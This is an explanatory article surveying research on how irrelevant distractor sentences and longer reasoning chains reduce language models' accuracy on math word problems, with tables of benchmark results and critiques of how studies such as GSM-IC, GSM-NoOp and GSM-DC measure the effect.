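Eve's marbles are a distractor. A solver who works backwards from Dee to Cal, Ben and Ann never uses them, while one who uses every number in order gets 21 instead of 9. The sentence about Eve doesn't change the chain, so this variant mainly tests whether a model picks the right quantities.

Some distractors are easier to rule out than others. In the table, each extra sentence goes right after the sentence about Ben, and the correct answer is always 9.

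| Kind of distractor | Extra sentence | Possible mistake | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | "The sky is blue." | There is no number to misuse | 9 |
| Unrelated number | "Ben's shoe size is 6." | Adding 6 to Ben's marbles | 21 |
| Same object, another owner | "Eve has 6 marbles." | Doubling Eve's marbles instead of Ben's | 7 |
| Computed from a needed quantity | "Eve has 6 more than Ben." | Using every number in order | 21 |
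| Remark about a needed quantity | "Two of Ben's marbles are smaller than the rest." | Subtracting 2 from Ben's marbles | 5 |

A solver can dismiss the sky and the shoe size by topic alone, but to dismiss "Eve has 6 marbles" it has to pay attention to the name. If Eve has 6 more than Ben, the sentence also mentions Ben, who is relevant to the answer, so the solver has to notice that Eve's number depends on Ben's and not the reverse. The small marbles do count towards Ben's total, and the solver has to judge whether their size makes a difference.

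A model can also misread any added sentence, so here too the specific wrong answer it gives is better evidence of a shortcut than the drop in accuracy.

### One irrelevant sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built a test called GSM-IC from 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They added one irrelevant sentence to each problem, varying whether it was on topic, whether it mentioned someone connected with a person in the problem, and whether its number was close in size to those in the problem. This produced 58,052 problems, and they tested models on 4,000 of them.

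In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24 now. The variant adds that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. This doesn't affect Jessica's age, but it implies that the father was 14 when Claire was born.

When it wrote out its steps, Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the versions with an extra sentence. Part of this drop may be a selection effect, because the team had kept only problems that one of its methods had already solved. Comparing kinds of extra sentence avoids this problem. Codex scored 80.7% when the sentence was off topic and 63.1% when it was on topic. Both kinds add one sentence, so length is unlikely to explain the gap. Accuracy also fell by about 8 points when the sentence used a name connected to those in the problem, and by about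 4 points when its number was similar in size to the problem's numbers.

Codex solved every version of only 6% of the 100 problems. Even an accurate model would score low on this measure, because each problem had about 40 versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 40 right only 13% of the time.

Using every number in the problem does not explain all the wrong answers. In one problem, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that each last two months, so a year's soap costs $48. The extra detail is that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. With one prompting method, the model used the 10 in its calculation and answered $960. With another, it left out the 10 but also did not account for a bar lasting two months, and answered $96.

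The errors also varied between attempts at the same problem. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 answers per problem and took the most common one, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7% of the problems. A fixed rule of using every number would not produce this pattern, so Codex seems to have chosen the right quantities on some attempts and the wrong ones on others.

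### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues made GSM-NoOp, the best-known set of this kind, by taking their GSM-Symbolic templates and adding clauses that seem relevant but require no operation. In their main example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and the much weaker Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

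Every model in the study did worse on GSM-NoOp. The largest drop, for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, was more than 65%, and even o1-preview declined significantly. Models often turned a remark into an operation because of a single word, which resembles the keyword rule. For example, they treated "discount" as multiplication whatever the context.

Mirzadeh and colleagues then gave the models eight solved examples to help them. In one version, all eight were variants of the test question without the irrelevant clause, so they showed which steps to take. Accuracy stayed about the same for several models, though some weaker ones improved greatly. In the other version, the examples were different GSM-NoOp questions whose solutions ignored the extra clause. Llama3-8B did no better with these, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. The researchers saw this as further evidence of pattern matching.

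### Whether the clause is really irrelevant

People usually mention a fact because it matters, and nearly every number in a school problem does. A reader might reasonably suppose that Oliver throws the small kiwis away. On this view, a model that subtracts five has made a sensible guess about an unclear question. The 2026 replication of GSM-Symbolic supports the objection, since the drop in accuracy nearly vanished once such clauses were removed.

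When Shi and colleagues added the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions," accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. The expectation that every fact in a question is relevant therefore explains some of the errors, but the model still often failed to ignore irrelevant facts even when told it could.

Mirzadeh's examples are a weaker reply than they seem, because a clause stands out when it appears after eight versions of the question without it, and a reader who expects facts to matter might give it more weight. Examples that contain such clauses but don't use them in the solution are a fairer test, and they did not help the two models in that experiment.

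Better evidence comes from distractors that clearly don't change the answer. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, added three kinds to Bangla versions of GSM8K and SVAMP problems. In the marble example, the first kind would give Eve some marbles of her own. The second would add a different property, such as the weight of Ben's marbles. The third would describe an event with no effect, such as Ben planning to give Ann two marbles and then changing his mind. After GPT-4.1 and a native speaker checked that the answers stayed the same, 3,685 problems remained.

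Al Nazi and colleagues found that models made the most errors when the added quantity belonged to another owner. Depending on the type of model, error rates were 46% to 94% with another owner, 24% to 81% with an extra property and 27% to 86% with a cancelled event. These rates include problems that the models would have failed anyway. If ambiguity caused most of the errors, the other owner's marbles should have been the easiest to ignore, because nobody would take Eve's marbles for Dee's.

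Shi and colleagues cite psychology studies, the earliest from 1979, in which irrelevant information also made some children and even adults worse at solving problems. But in the 2024 study of altered puzzles from cognitive psychology, people found the puzzle easier when the number of walkers no longer mattered, while models did worse. A fair comparison requires testing models and people on the same problems.

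### Length and relevance

Adding distractors makes a problem longer, so a model might fail because of the length alone. Zhou and colleagues padded *GSM-∞* problems with related distractors to about 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. The table gives each model's overall score, which is the area under its curve of accuracy against number of operations, averaged over three sets of problems. A score of 100 corresponds to one operation at perfect accuracy.

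| Model | No distractors | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,606 | 935 | 477 | 314 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,842 | 1,182 | 896 | 813 |
| Mistral Large | 2,508 | 914 | 564 | 319 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2,187 | 927 | 682 | 564 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,542 | 479 | 395 | 356 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,236 | 401 | 338 | 276 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 618 | 184 | 150 | 109 |

Without distractors, DeepSeek-V3 scored highest of these models, but distractors cut its score by 74% at 8,000 tokens and 91% at 32,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell by 58% and 71%. At 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 scored below Llama 3.1 70B, which had less than half DeepSeek-V3's score without distractors. A model's ability to follow a long chain therefore poorly predicts how well it ignores distractors. Zhou and colleagues left reasoning models out of this test because these models were too slow or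 expensive.

These scores cannot separate the effect of length from that of relevance, because the longer problems also contain more distractors. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher, 2025) also varies both at once, but in a different way. In one condition, it tested 13 models on GSM8K questions followed by encyclopedia pages, financial reports and news articles that filled up to 90% of a model's context window. In another, it added only a few related details, such as that a woman who eats omelettes is a fitness enthusiast.

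GPT-4o lost 62.5 points with the long documents and none with the related details. OpenAI's o1-preview lost 3.6 points in each condition. The drop depended little on how many steps a problem needed.

Length evidently mattered a great deal for GPT-4o, but the design exaggerates its effect. The question came before a huge amount of text, so the model had to refer back to it, and the prompt introduced the documents as context that "you may find useful". The related details often contained no numbers that the model could misuse. Each condition used a fresh sample of 56 problems, so differences of up to about 11 points could be due to chance.

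A cleaner test keeps the length and the numbers fixed and changes only how relevant the extra clause seems. Mirzadeh's team never released GSM-NoOp, so Qu and Gomes (2026) made their own version in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. They paired it with a control set of neutral descriptions with the same length and numbers. They describe the neutral clauses as less distracting, which fits the gap between on-topic and off-topic sentences in GSM-IC. Both results concern a single added clause, so they don't show that adding thousands of tokens is harmless.

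### Recent reasoning models

A single irrelevant sentence no longer causes reasoning models much trouble. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers kept high accuracy on GSM-IC even when they reasoned at length. Distractors can still lower accuracy on harder material. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that, on school problems in Bangla, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy with two distractors, and that DeepSeek V3 fell further behind as the number of distractors grew.

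*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven reasoning models on eleven tests, each under four conditions: no added text, a random document, a random chat history, and misleading text that a language model had written to resemble the question. A filter removed cases in which the added text might help. One of the tests was AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong high school students.

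| Model | AIME 2025, nothing extra | Random document | Random chat | Text resembling the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 82.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 76.0% | 69.8% | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3% | 63.2% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the drops of a few points may be due to luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the drops for Qwen3 4B and the 35-point drop for DeepSeek-R1. For most of the models, a random document lowered math scores about as much as text that resembled the question.

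The averages over all eleven tests fell much more, by 30% to 81%, when the added text resembled the question. But those tests also cover document search, tool use and social bias, where misleading text can directly suggest a wrong answer. The 81% drop is for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and depends heavily on the method of averaging. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down, and this model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, its drop is 45%.

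Lee and colleagues also sorted the distractors by their similarity to the question. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the reasoning grew longer. Longer distractors did not lead to longer replies. The researchers conclude that the models treat similar text as useful information, and that distractor length is not the main cause. But the most similar distractors were probably the ones written to mislead, so part of the trend may be due to the kind of text rather than its similarity to the question.

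### Longer thinking about two pieces of fruit

Gema and colleagues used a simple counting task to test whether models ignore distractors better when they have more time to think. Each prompt begins with two items, such as an apple and an orange, and ends by asking how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. The prompt also includes one to five distractors between the items and the question, either statements full of numbers or pieces of Python code. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the study, the distractor is a friend's riddle with a 61% probability that the fruits are specific varieties.

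The team varied the amount of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled set-up, they asked for a particular amount, from none to thousands of tokens. In the natural set-up, they let each model decide how much to reason, collected five answers to every question and ranked the answers by length.

With numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. This happened both in the controlled set-up, where the researchers set the amount of reasoning, and in the natural set-up, where they did not. With Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled set-up. DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five numerical distractors dropped from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but only in the natural set-up. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was stable in the controlled set-up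 and declined slightly in the natural one, possibly because o3 wrote less than the other two models. With Python code, o3 did better with more reasoning in the controlled set-up.

A comment on the LessWrong post *Inverse scaling in test time compute* offers another explanation, that confusion may cause a model both to write more and to get the answer wrong. This is a serious problem for the evidence from the natural set-up, including DeepSeek R1's large drop. It is less of a problem for Claude Opus 4's result in the controlled set-up. There, the researchers chose the amount of reasoning and averaged over all the questions, so confusion on a particular question cannot have influenced that choice.

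The controlled prompts raise a different doubt because they used phrases such as "think harder", which might also make a person suspect a trick in a question about an apple and an orange. Gema and colleagues note that trying to use all the available information may be a desirable habit, even though it leads to wrong answers here. The models' written reasoning often raised the simple answer and then returned to the distractors.

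A variant of the task provides clearer evidence of a shortcut. Its questions imitate famous puzzles. For example, one describes a room of n people with a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models often recognised the birthday paradox and applied its complicated solution. In the controlled set-up, adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise. This would help a model that recalls a solution template, but not one that reads the question carefully.

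### Choosing quantities and computing with them

In the kiwi problem, o1-mini doubled Friday's 44 to get 88, subtracted the 5 small kiwis to get 83, and added the three days correctly. Its only mistake was subtracting the small kiwis. A model can therefore compute step by step and still fail to select the right quantities. Qu and Gomes reach a similar conclusion by examining the internals of Llama 3.3 70B, where they trace the failures to the stage where the model plans its operations.

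Al Nazi and colleagues tried to improve the selection of quantities directly. In their method, also called DAGGER, the model writes a dependency graph, labels each quantity as needed or as a distractor, and marks one as the answer. A program then follows the graph's arrows backwards from the answer, so a quantity with no path to the answer cannot affect the result. The table shows results on the Bangla version of SVAMP, whose problems are short.

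| Model and method | Original problems | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, written steps | 53.7% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, written steps | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, graph, no extra training | 74.2% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, graph, extra training | 78.8% | 66.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B, long reasoning | 81.1% | 66.9% |

Without extra training, writing a graph hardly changed Gemma's accuracy on the original problems but raised it by 12 points on those with distractors. We would expect this if the model could already do the calculations and mainly needed help choosing which quantities to include. The program also did the arithmetic, but if that explained the gain, accuracy on the original problems should have risen too. On the longer problems from GSM8K, the model, again without extra training, often struggled with the graph format and did worse than with written steps, both with and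 without distractors.

The labels had a similar effect. When Al Nazi and colleagues trained the 12B model without them, its accuracy was only 0.6 points lower on the original problems but 5 points lower on problems with distractors. After full training with the labels, the model nearly matched Qwen 3 8B on problems with distractors while writing about a ninth as much. Distractors still lowered its accuracy by 12 points, because a model can draw a wrong arrow in a graph as well as choose a wrong number in a sentence.

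Rewarding models for picking out the useful information also helps. Lee and colleagues trained three models with this reward in addition to the usual one for a right answer. The models' average scores were higher than with the usual reward alone for every kind of distractor, and the share of reasoning that followed distractors fell during training.

Besides disrupting selection, distractors make arithmetic less accurate, as Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* Distractors can also make a model lose a needed fact, which is how Maria's soap bill came to $96. To tell these failures apart, researchers have to look at which quantities a solution uses. Doubling Eve's 13 marbles instead of Ben's 7 is a selection error, while doubling 7 and getting 16 is an arithmetic error.

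## Varying chain length and distractors together

Most tests of chain length or distractors examine only one of the two. *BanglaMATH* examines both, but reports accuracy separately by number of steps and by number of distractors. Every model scores below 50% on problems with four or more steps. These results don't show how the models would do on long problems with many distractors, and adding the two drops in accuracy together would give a poor estimate.

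A grid fills this gap by varying chain length across rows and the number of distractors across columns, with a separate set of problems in each cell. In the marble problem, moving down the grid adds people between Ann and Dee, and moving right adds distractors like Eve. A careful but fallible reader and a shortcut can have the same scores along one row or column, but they produce different patterns across the whole grid.

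### What a careful reader would score

Let k be the chain length and m the number of distractors. At each hop, a careful reader picks the right quantities with probability s(m), then combines them correctly with probability p. If mistakes are independent, the reader's accuracy is (p × s(m))^k. Without distractors, s is 1 and the accuracy is p^k. The table uses p = 0.98 and an assumed s of 0.97 when there are many distractors.

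| Chain length | No distractors | Many distractors | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 96% | 90% | 6% |
| 20 hops | 67% | 36% | 46% |

This reader is equally distractible at every hop, but distractors lower its accuracy by 6 points on short problems and about 30 on long ones. Someone who measured the two effects separately would find that a longer chain lowers accuracy by 29 points and distractors lower it by 6. Adding the two, they would expect 61% on long problems with distractors, and might mistake the actual 36% for evidence of a special weakness.

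If the sentences follow the order of the chain, a solver that uses every number in order is right at every length until even one distractor like Eve's is added, and then it is wrong at every length. Its accuracy falls to zero between the first two columns, while the careful reader's declines gradually from left to right, and faster in the lower rows.

A real model might use the shortcut on only some problems. If it does so on 30% of problems at every chain length, adding the first distractor removes about 30% of its right answers in every row. The careful reader loses a share of 1 − s(m)^k, which grows with chain length. This share is more informative than the drop in percentage points, which depends on how much accuracy there was to lose. At 100 hops, the careful reader in the table loses most of its right answers, but its accuracy falls only from 13% to about 1%.

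A model can depart from the formula without using a shortcut, because the formula is only a baseline for careful reading. A longer text takes more searching, so s may fall as the chain grows even if the number of distractors stays the same. A reader who works backwards from the question may hardly notice the distractors, which would keep s close to 1.

### The GSM-DC grid

Yang and colleagues built a grid of this kind, called GSM-DC (Grade School Math with Distracting Context). Their program generates a dependency graph, finds the quantities that lead to the answer, and adds a chosen number of distractors. Some distractors have values of their own and others depend on existing quantities, but like Eve's marbles, none affects the answer. The sentences follow iGSM's templates, and the arithmetic is modulo 5.

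In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, and Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, or 4. The Arts Campus has 4 times as many meat markets as Science Park has Zion Markets, so it has 4 × 4 = 16, which is 1 modulo 5. One distractor gives the number of T&T Supermarkets on another campus. The other sets the number of seafood supermarkets on the Arts Campus equal to the sum of the three needed quantities.

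The grid covers problems of two to five steps with 1 to 15 distractors, and each cell has 100 problems. Stating a given number counts as a step, as it counts as an operation in iGSM, so a two-step problem has only one hop and a five-step problem has at most four. Yang and colleagues tested Grok-3-Beta, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini and three Llama models. They gave the models five solved examples and a background paragraph on how the quantities were related, which may have made the distractors easier to reject.

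Each solution received three scores:

- The step score requires every equation to be correct and to use only quantities that the solution has already defined.
- The path score requires the solution to include all the needed quantities and no others, whatever the arithmetic.
- The answer score requires only the right final number.

In one example, GPT-4o mini chose the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 as 0, when the result modulo 5 is 4, so it passed on path but failed on steps and answer.

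All six models did worse as the number of distractors grew, and all three scores declined. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step score fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. With 100 problems per cell, 24-point drops are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The range starts at one distractor, so the grid lacks the zero-distractor column that would best separate careful reading from using every number. The results still provide some evidence, because a solver that used every number would already fail with one distractor and so could not have produced Grok-3-Beta's 43% or the gradual decline that followed.

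### Whether distractors do more harm in longer chains

Yang and colleagues conclude that distractors lower accuracy more steeply in longer problems. They describe the error rate as roughly proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors, so a larger δ means errors grow faster as distractors are added. For Grok-3-Beta, they report a δ of 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five.

The second exponent, 0.49, does not fit the paper's own results. At five steps, Grok-3-Beta's error rate rose from 57% to 81% as the number of distractors went from 1 to 15, which gives an exponent of ln(81 ÷ 57) ÷ ln(15), or about 0.13. An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by 3.8, to 215%. GPT-4.1's error rate rose from 74% to 98% over the same range, which gives an exponent of about 0.10.

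The conclusion may still be correct, but the idealised reader's scores would lead to it too. If Grok-3-Beta were such a reader, its success rate per step would be 84% with one distractor and 72% with fifteen, the fifth roots of its five-step scores. At those rates, it would score 71% and 51% on two-step problems. The extra distractors would reduce its right answers by 28% at two steps and 56% at five, even though it would be no more distractible in the longer problems.

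This reader's exponent would fall from 0.19 at two steps to 0.13 at five, because an error rate already above half has little room to grow. The exponent is therefore a poor measure of how distractible a model is at different chain lengths.

A better test would predict the five-step scores from the two-step ones. If a model solves 60% of two-step problems with a given number of distractors, the formula predicts 0.6^(5/2), or 28%, at five steps with the same number. A much lower measured score would mean that longer problems make each step less reliable. Yang and colleagues have the data for this comparison in their grid, but they do not make it.

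### The all-or-nothing step score

A single wrong equation fails the whole solution, so the step score is low even for a model that gets most steps right. A model that gets each step right 84% of the time fails more than half of five-step solutions. This standard is reasonable for stepwise computation, but it gives zero to both a wild guess and a solution that is sound except for one error.

The score may also reject valid solutions. Suppose a solver calculates the number of seafood supermarkets, never uses it, and correctly answers that there is 1 meat market. The extra calculation doesn't affect the answer, but the solution fails on path because it includes an unneeded quantity. It presumably fails on steps too, since Yang and colleagues describe the path score as the more relaxed of the two. Feeding every number in the text into the answer gives a wrong result, but merely working out every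 quantity does not.

Answer scores stayed relatively high as distractors increased. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the strict solution format, which the models learned from the examples. Guessing could also contribute, because there are only five possible answers. If GPT-4.1 solved 2% of the problems with sound reasoning and guessed at random on the rest, it would get about 22% of the answers right. It could score higher by favouring 0, the most common answer in iGSM's modulo 5 problems.

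An answer score far above that level would suggest that many of the rejected solutions had reached the correct answer. Some of GPT-4.1's drop from 26% to 2% could then come from unnecessary calculations rather than from using the wrong quantities. Researchers could check this by separately counting solutions that compute a distractor without using it and solutions that use one to get the answer.

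### Training with distractors

Yang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, on 30,000 problems of 2 to 15 steps and tested it on problems of up to 22 steps. They trained separate versions on clean problems (those without distractors), on problems with light, medium or hard levels of distractors, and on a mixture. The table shows each version's step scores.

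| Training problems | 2–15 steps, clean | 2–15 steps, distractors | 16–22 steps, clean | 16–22 steps, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82% | 36% | 17% | 13% |
| Light | 67% | 65% | 7% | 7% |
| Medium | 69% | 66% | 10% | 7% |
| Hard | 82% | 78% | 20% | 19% |
| Mixed | 78% | 73% | 16% | 15% |

The model trained without distractors scored 82% on test problems without them and 36% on problems with them. Every quantity in its training problems was needed, so training rewarded using all of them as much as following the dependency graph. Training with hard distractors raised the score on distractor problems from 36% to 78% without lowering the score on clean ones.

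The clean version also made more arithmetic mistakes. When it chose the right path on distractor problems of up to 15 steps, all its equations were correct 87% of the time, compared with 98% for the mixed version.

On problems longer than those in the training data, training with hard distractors raised the score only from 13% to 19%. The model trained this way did almost as badly on these longer problems without distractors, so its main difficulty was length. It had learned to choose the right quantities in problems of familiar length, but this did little to help it follow longer chains.

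Independent errors at each step cannot explain how fast accuracy fell beyond 15 steps. The mixed version solved 33% of 16-step problems with distractors. At the same success rate per step, it would have solved 22% of 22-step problems, but it solved only 6%, about the same as the clean version. Its path and step scores were almost identical at these lengths, so nearly all the failures came from using the wrong quantities rather than from wrong arithmetic. This suggests that the mixed version uses a procedure that works only up to about the trained length, although longer problems also require more searching.

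The light version's results raise some doubt about the smaller differences. Its training was very similar to the clean version's, since the light level has at most two distractors per problem and none in problems with 11 or more steps. Yet it scored 15 points lower on clean problems within the trained lengths and 10 points lower beyond them. If such a small change in training can have this effect, perhaps because training runs vary by chance, the rise from 13% to 19% is weak evidence that hard distractors help with longer chains. The improvement within the trained lengths is much more convincing, since all four versions trained with distractors scored at least 65%, compared with 36% for the clean one.

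Yang and colleagues also had the model generate several versions of each step and used a second model to score the partial solutions and keep the best. This search raised the hard version's score on distractor problems from 78% to 79% at the trained lengths and from 19% to 24% at longer ones.

### When chain length and distractors change together

GSM-DC limits the size of the dependency graph, so a longer path to the answer leaves less room for distractors. At two steps, hard problems have at least five distractors, which make up at least 71% of the statements. From 16 steps on, hard problems have at least two, which can make up as little as 11%. One third of the distractor problems at these lengths come from the light level and so contain no distractors.

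This limit distorts the comparison between short and long problems. When distractors appeared, the clean version kept 44% of its score within the trained lengths and 77% beyond them. The score more likely held up better on longer problems because they had fewer distractors than because distractors do less harm in them. Yang and colleagues concluded from their prompting tests that distractors do more harm in longer problems.

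*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026), a test of factual questions, has the opposite problem because its longer questions come with more distractors. A typical question asks for the county of someone's birthplace, so the model has to find the birthplace first. The test replaces the real facts with invented ones so that models cannot answer from memory, then adds false trails, which are chains of plausible but irrelevant facts. A question with two hops gets two false trails, and one with four hops gets four, each leaving the true chain at a different hop.

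| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 45.1% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 43.8% | 36.7% | 31.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.5% | 39.7% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8% | 17.0% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.9% | 15.5% | 7.4% |

Yun and colleagues designed the test to get harder by lengthening the chain and adding distractors at the same time, and they attribute the decline to both. How much each contributed cannot be determined from the scores. The number of false facts also grows faster than the number of hops. A two-hop question has at most three false facts, but a four-hop question can have up to ten, because a trail that leaves the true chain at the first hop needs four, one that leaves at the second needs three, and so on.

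Removing the false trails raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 47.7% to 50.9% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 19.3% to 24.8%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.3% in the main results, apparently under the same conditions that gave 47.7% here. That 3.4-point difference is slightly larger than the model's 3.2-point gain from removing the false trails. Yun and colleagues also report these results only for all chain lengths combined. Separate scores for each length, with and without false trails, would show whether the effect of false trails varies with chain length.

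Slips at each hop don't explain GPT-4o's results well. If they were its only errors, a model that solved 43.8% of the two-hop questions, as it did, would solve only 19% of the four-hop ones, even with no extra distractors. GPT-4o solved 31.9%, so many of its errors must have had other causes. Some may have been correct answers that were marked wrong for their wording, because the test accepted only an exact match.

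Fixing the total number of statements causes a different problem, because removing distractors then means adding needed statements, which makes the chain longer. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025) point out that Zhou and colleagues did not vary distractors independently of length in *GSM-∞*, but their own logic puzzles, in *CogniLoad*, have this problem. Each puzzle describes several people, lists changes such as "The people wearing green socks listen to electronic music", and then asks about one person. The team varied the difficulty of the rules, the number of changes (20 to 250) and the share that affected the person asked about (5% to 95%), and tested 22 models on every combination.

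Most models did worst when between a quarter and a half of the changes were relevant. GPT-5's accuracy was 97% when nearly all the changes were distractors, 89% in the middle of the range, and 91% when nearly all were relevant. Kaiser and colleagues take this as a sign that models have particular difficulty with intermediate shares of distractors.

A careful reader could show the same pattern. Suppose a text has 100 statements, some needed and the rest distractors, and each needed step fails with a probability of 0.1% plus 0.01% for every distractor. The reader's accuracy is 95% with 5 needed statements, 74% with 50 and 87% with 95. Accuracy is lowest in the middle because the text with 5 needed statements has few steps to get wrong and the text with 95 has few distractors.

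### What a clean grid has to hold fixed

A fair comparison has to control the length of the text and the type, position and density of the distractors. Text length is the easiest to check. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models on logic problems with chains of 5 to 20 steps and 0 to 20 distractors. Given a shuffled list of rules and facts, the models had to judge whether a conclusion was true, false or impossible to determine. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 76.7% without distractors and 50.4% with twenty. The twenty distractors added about 600 tokens, but the model scored 75.7% when 600 tokens of filler were added instead, so the extra length explains very little of the drop.

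Qwen3-32B's accuracy also declined gradually as the team added five distractors at a time, from 76.7% to 69.6%, 62.0%, 58.7% and 50.4%. A rule that used every statement should have failed almost completely at the first increase. The strongest models lost very little accuracy, with Gemini 3.1 Pro falling from 99.7% to 98.8% and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort from 98.1% to 96.4%. Zheng and colleagues do not report accuracy for each combination of chain length and distractor count, but they could, because they have 144 problems for each combination.

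In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant filler can weaken a model's support for the right answer without suggesting a wrong one. In their example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the model's internal score for "Berlin". According to *Reasoning Shift* (2026), irrelevant text can also change how much reasoning a model writes, even when the model identifies the text as irrelevant and moves on. A grid should therefore include versions of its distractor-free problems both with and without filler.

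The type of distractor has to stay the same across chain lengths because some types cause many more errors than others, as Al Nazi and colleagues found. If the distractors were mostly unrelated numbers in short problems and mostly counts of other people's marbles in long ones, longer chains would seem to make models more distractible. Position also matters because a distractor between two needed sentences separates them, while one at the end does not. Shuffling the sentences avoids a consistent bias, but each problem then needs several random orders to average out the effect of any single order.

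Distractor density is harder to control because the number of distractors and their density cannot both stay the same as the chain grows. In a marble problem, a chain of 3 hops needs 4 statements and a chain of 19 needs 20. The table shows three versions, each with 40 sentences before the question.

| Version | Needed statements | Distractors | Filler sentences | Distractor density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
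| 3 hops | 4 | 4 | 32 | 50% |
| 19 hops, same number of distractors | 20 | 4 | 16 | 17% |
| 19 hops, same density | 20 | 20 | 0 | 50% |

Each version also needs a counterpart that replaces the distractors with filler of the same length. Researchers can then calculate the share of right answers that the distractors remove. With the same number of distractors, a model that reads carefully should lose a larger share at 19 hops than at 3. A model that uses every number on a fixed fraction of problems should lose about the same share at both lengths, and its wrong answers should match those produced by using every number.

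## Answering with and without written steps

A model that solves the marble problem in writing may fail it when it must reply with only the number. In 2021, a model that Cobbe and colleagues tested solved about four times as many school math problems when it wrote out its steps as when it gave only the answer. A model can also use different procedures in the two conditions. The models trained on iGSM, for example, always write their steps, so their results are weak evidence of how a model answers directly.

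### One pass through the layers

To answer the marble problem without writing out steps, a transformer has to complete all three hops in one pass through its layers, working out Ben's 7 in one layer, Cal's 14 in a later one and Dee's 9 in a third after that. A model with too few layers for the hops cannot finish. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that the number of layers strictly limits how many steps a model can carry out without writing.

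Written steps avoid this limit by storing each result in the text. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) describes the process as a loop. Given 3 + (2 − 1) × 5, a model that answers directly outputs 8 after one pass. A model that writes its steps first outputs 3 + 1 × 5, then rereads the problem with this line added, outputs 3 + 5, and then outputs 8. Each round needs only enough layers for one operation, however long the chain is.

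A model answering directly can handle more than one hop per layer when the chain can be rearranged. For example, a chain of 15 additions joins 16 numbers, and a solver that adds them in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, needs only four rounds. It gets the right total without computing most of the chain's intermediate quantities. Direct answering therefore favours procedures that replace a long chain with one big sum.

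A lower score when a model answers without written steps is not by itself a sign of a shortcut, because most people also do worse at arithmetic without paper.

### Number chaining and subtracted variables

Lin and colleagues trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch to give direct answers to chains of additions and subtractions, modulo 23. The training problems had one to five steps, and each step after the first combined the previous result with a new number. A typical problem would be:

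> a = 1 + 2, b = 10 − a, c = b + 4. What is c?

Solving step by step gives a = 3, b = 7 and c = 11. Number chaining fails here because the second equation subtracts a variable, so chaining gives 1 + 2 − 10 + 4 = −3, or 20 modulo 23.

In the first experiment, the equations always followed the order of the chain. The model solved every kind of problem it had trained on with 100% accuracy, as well as 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones. Subtracted variables made little difference, even at seven steps. No test problem began with the same calculations as a training problem, though the first step could match, so the model could not rely on remembered partial results.

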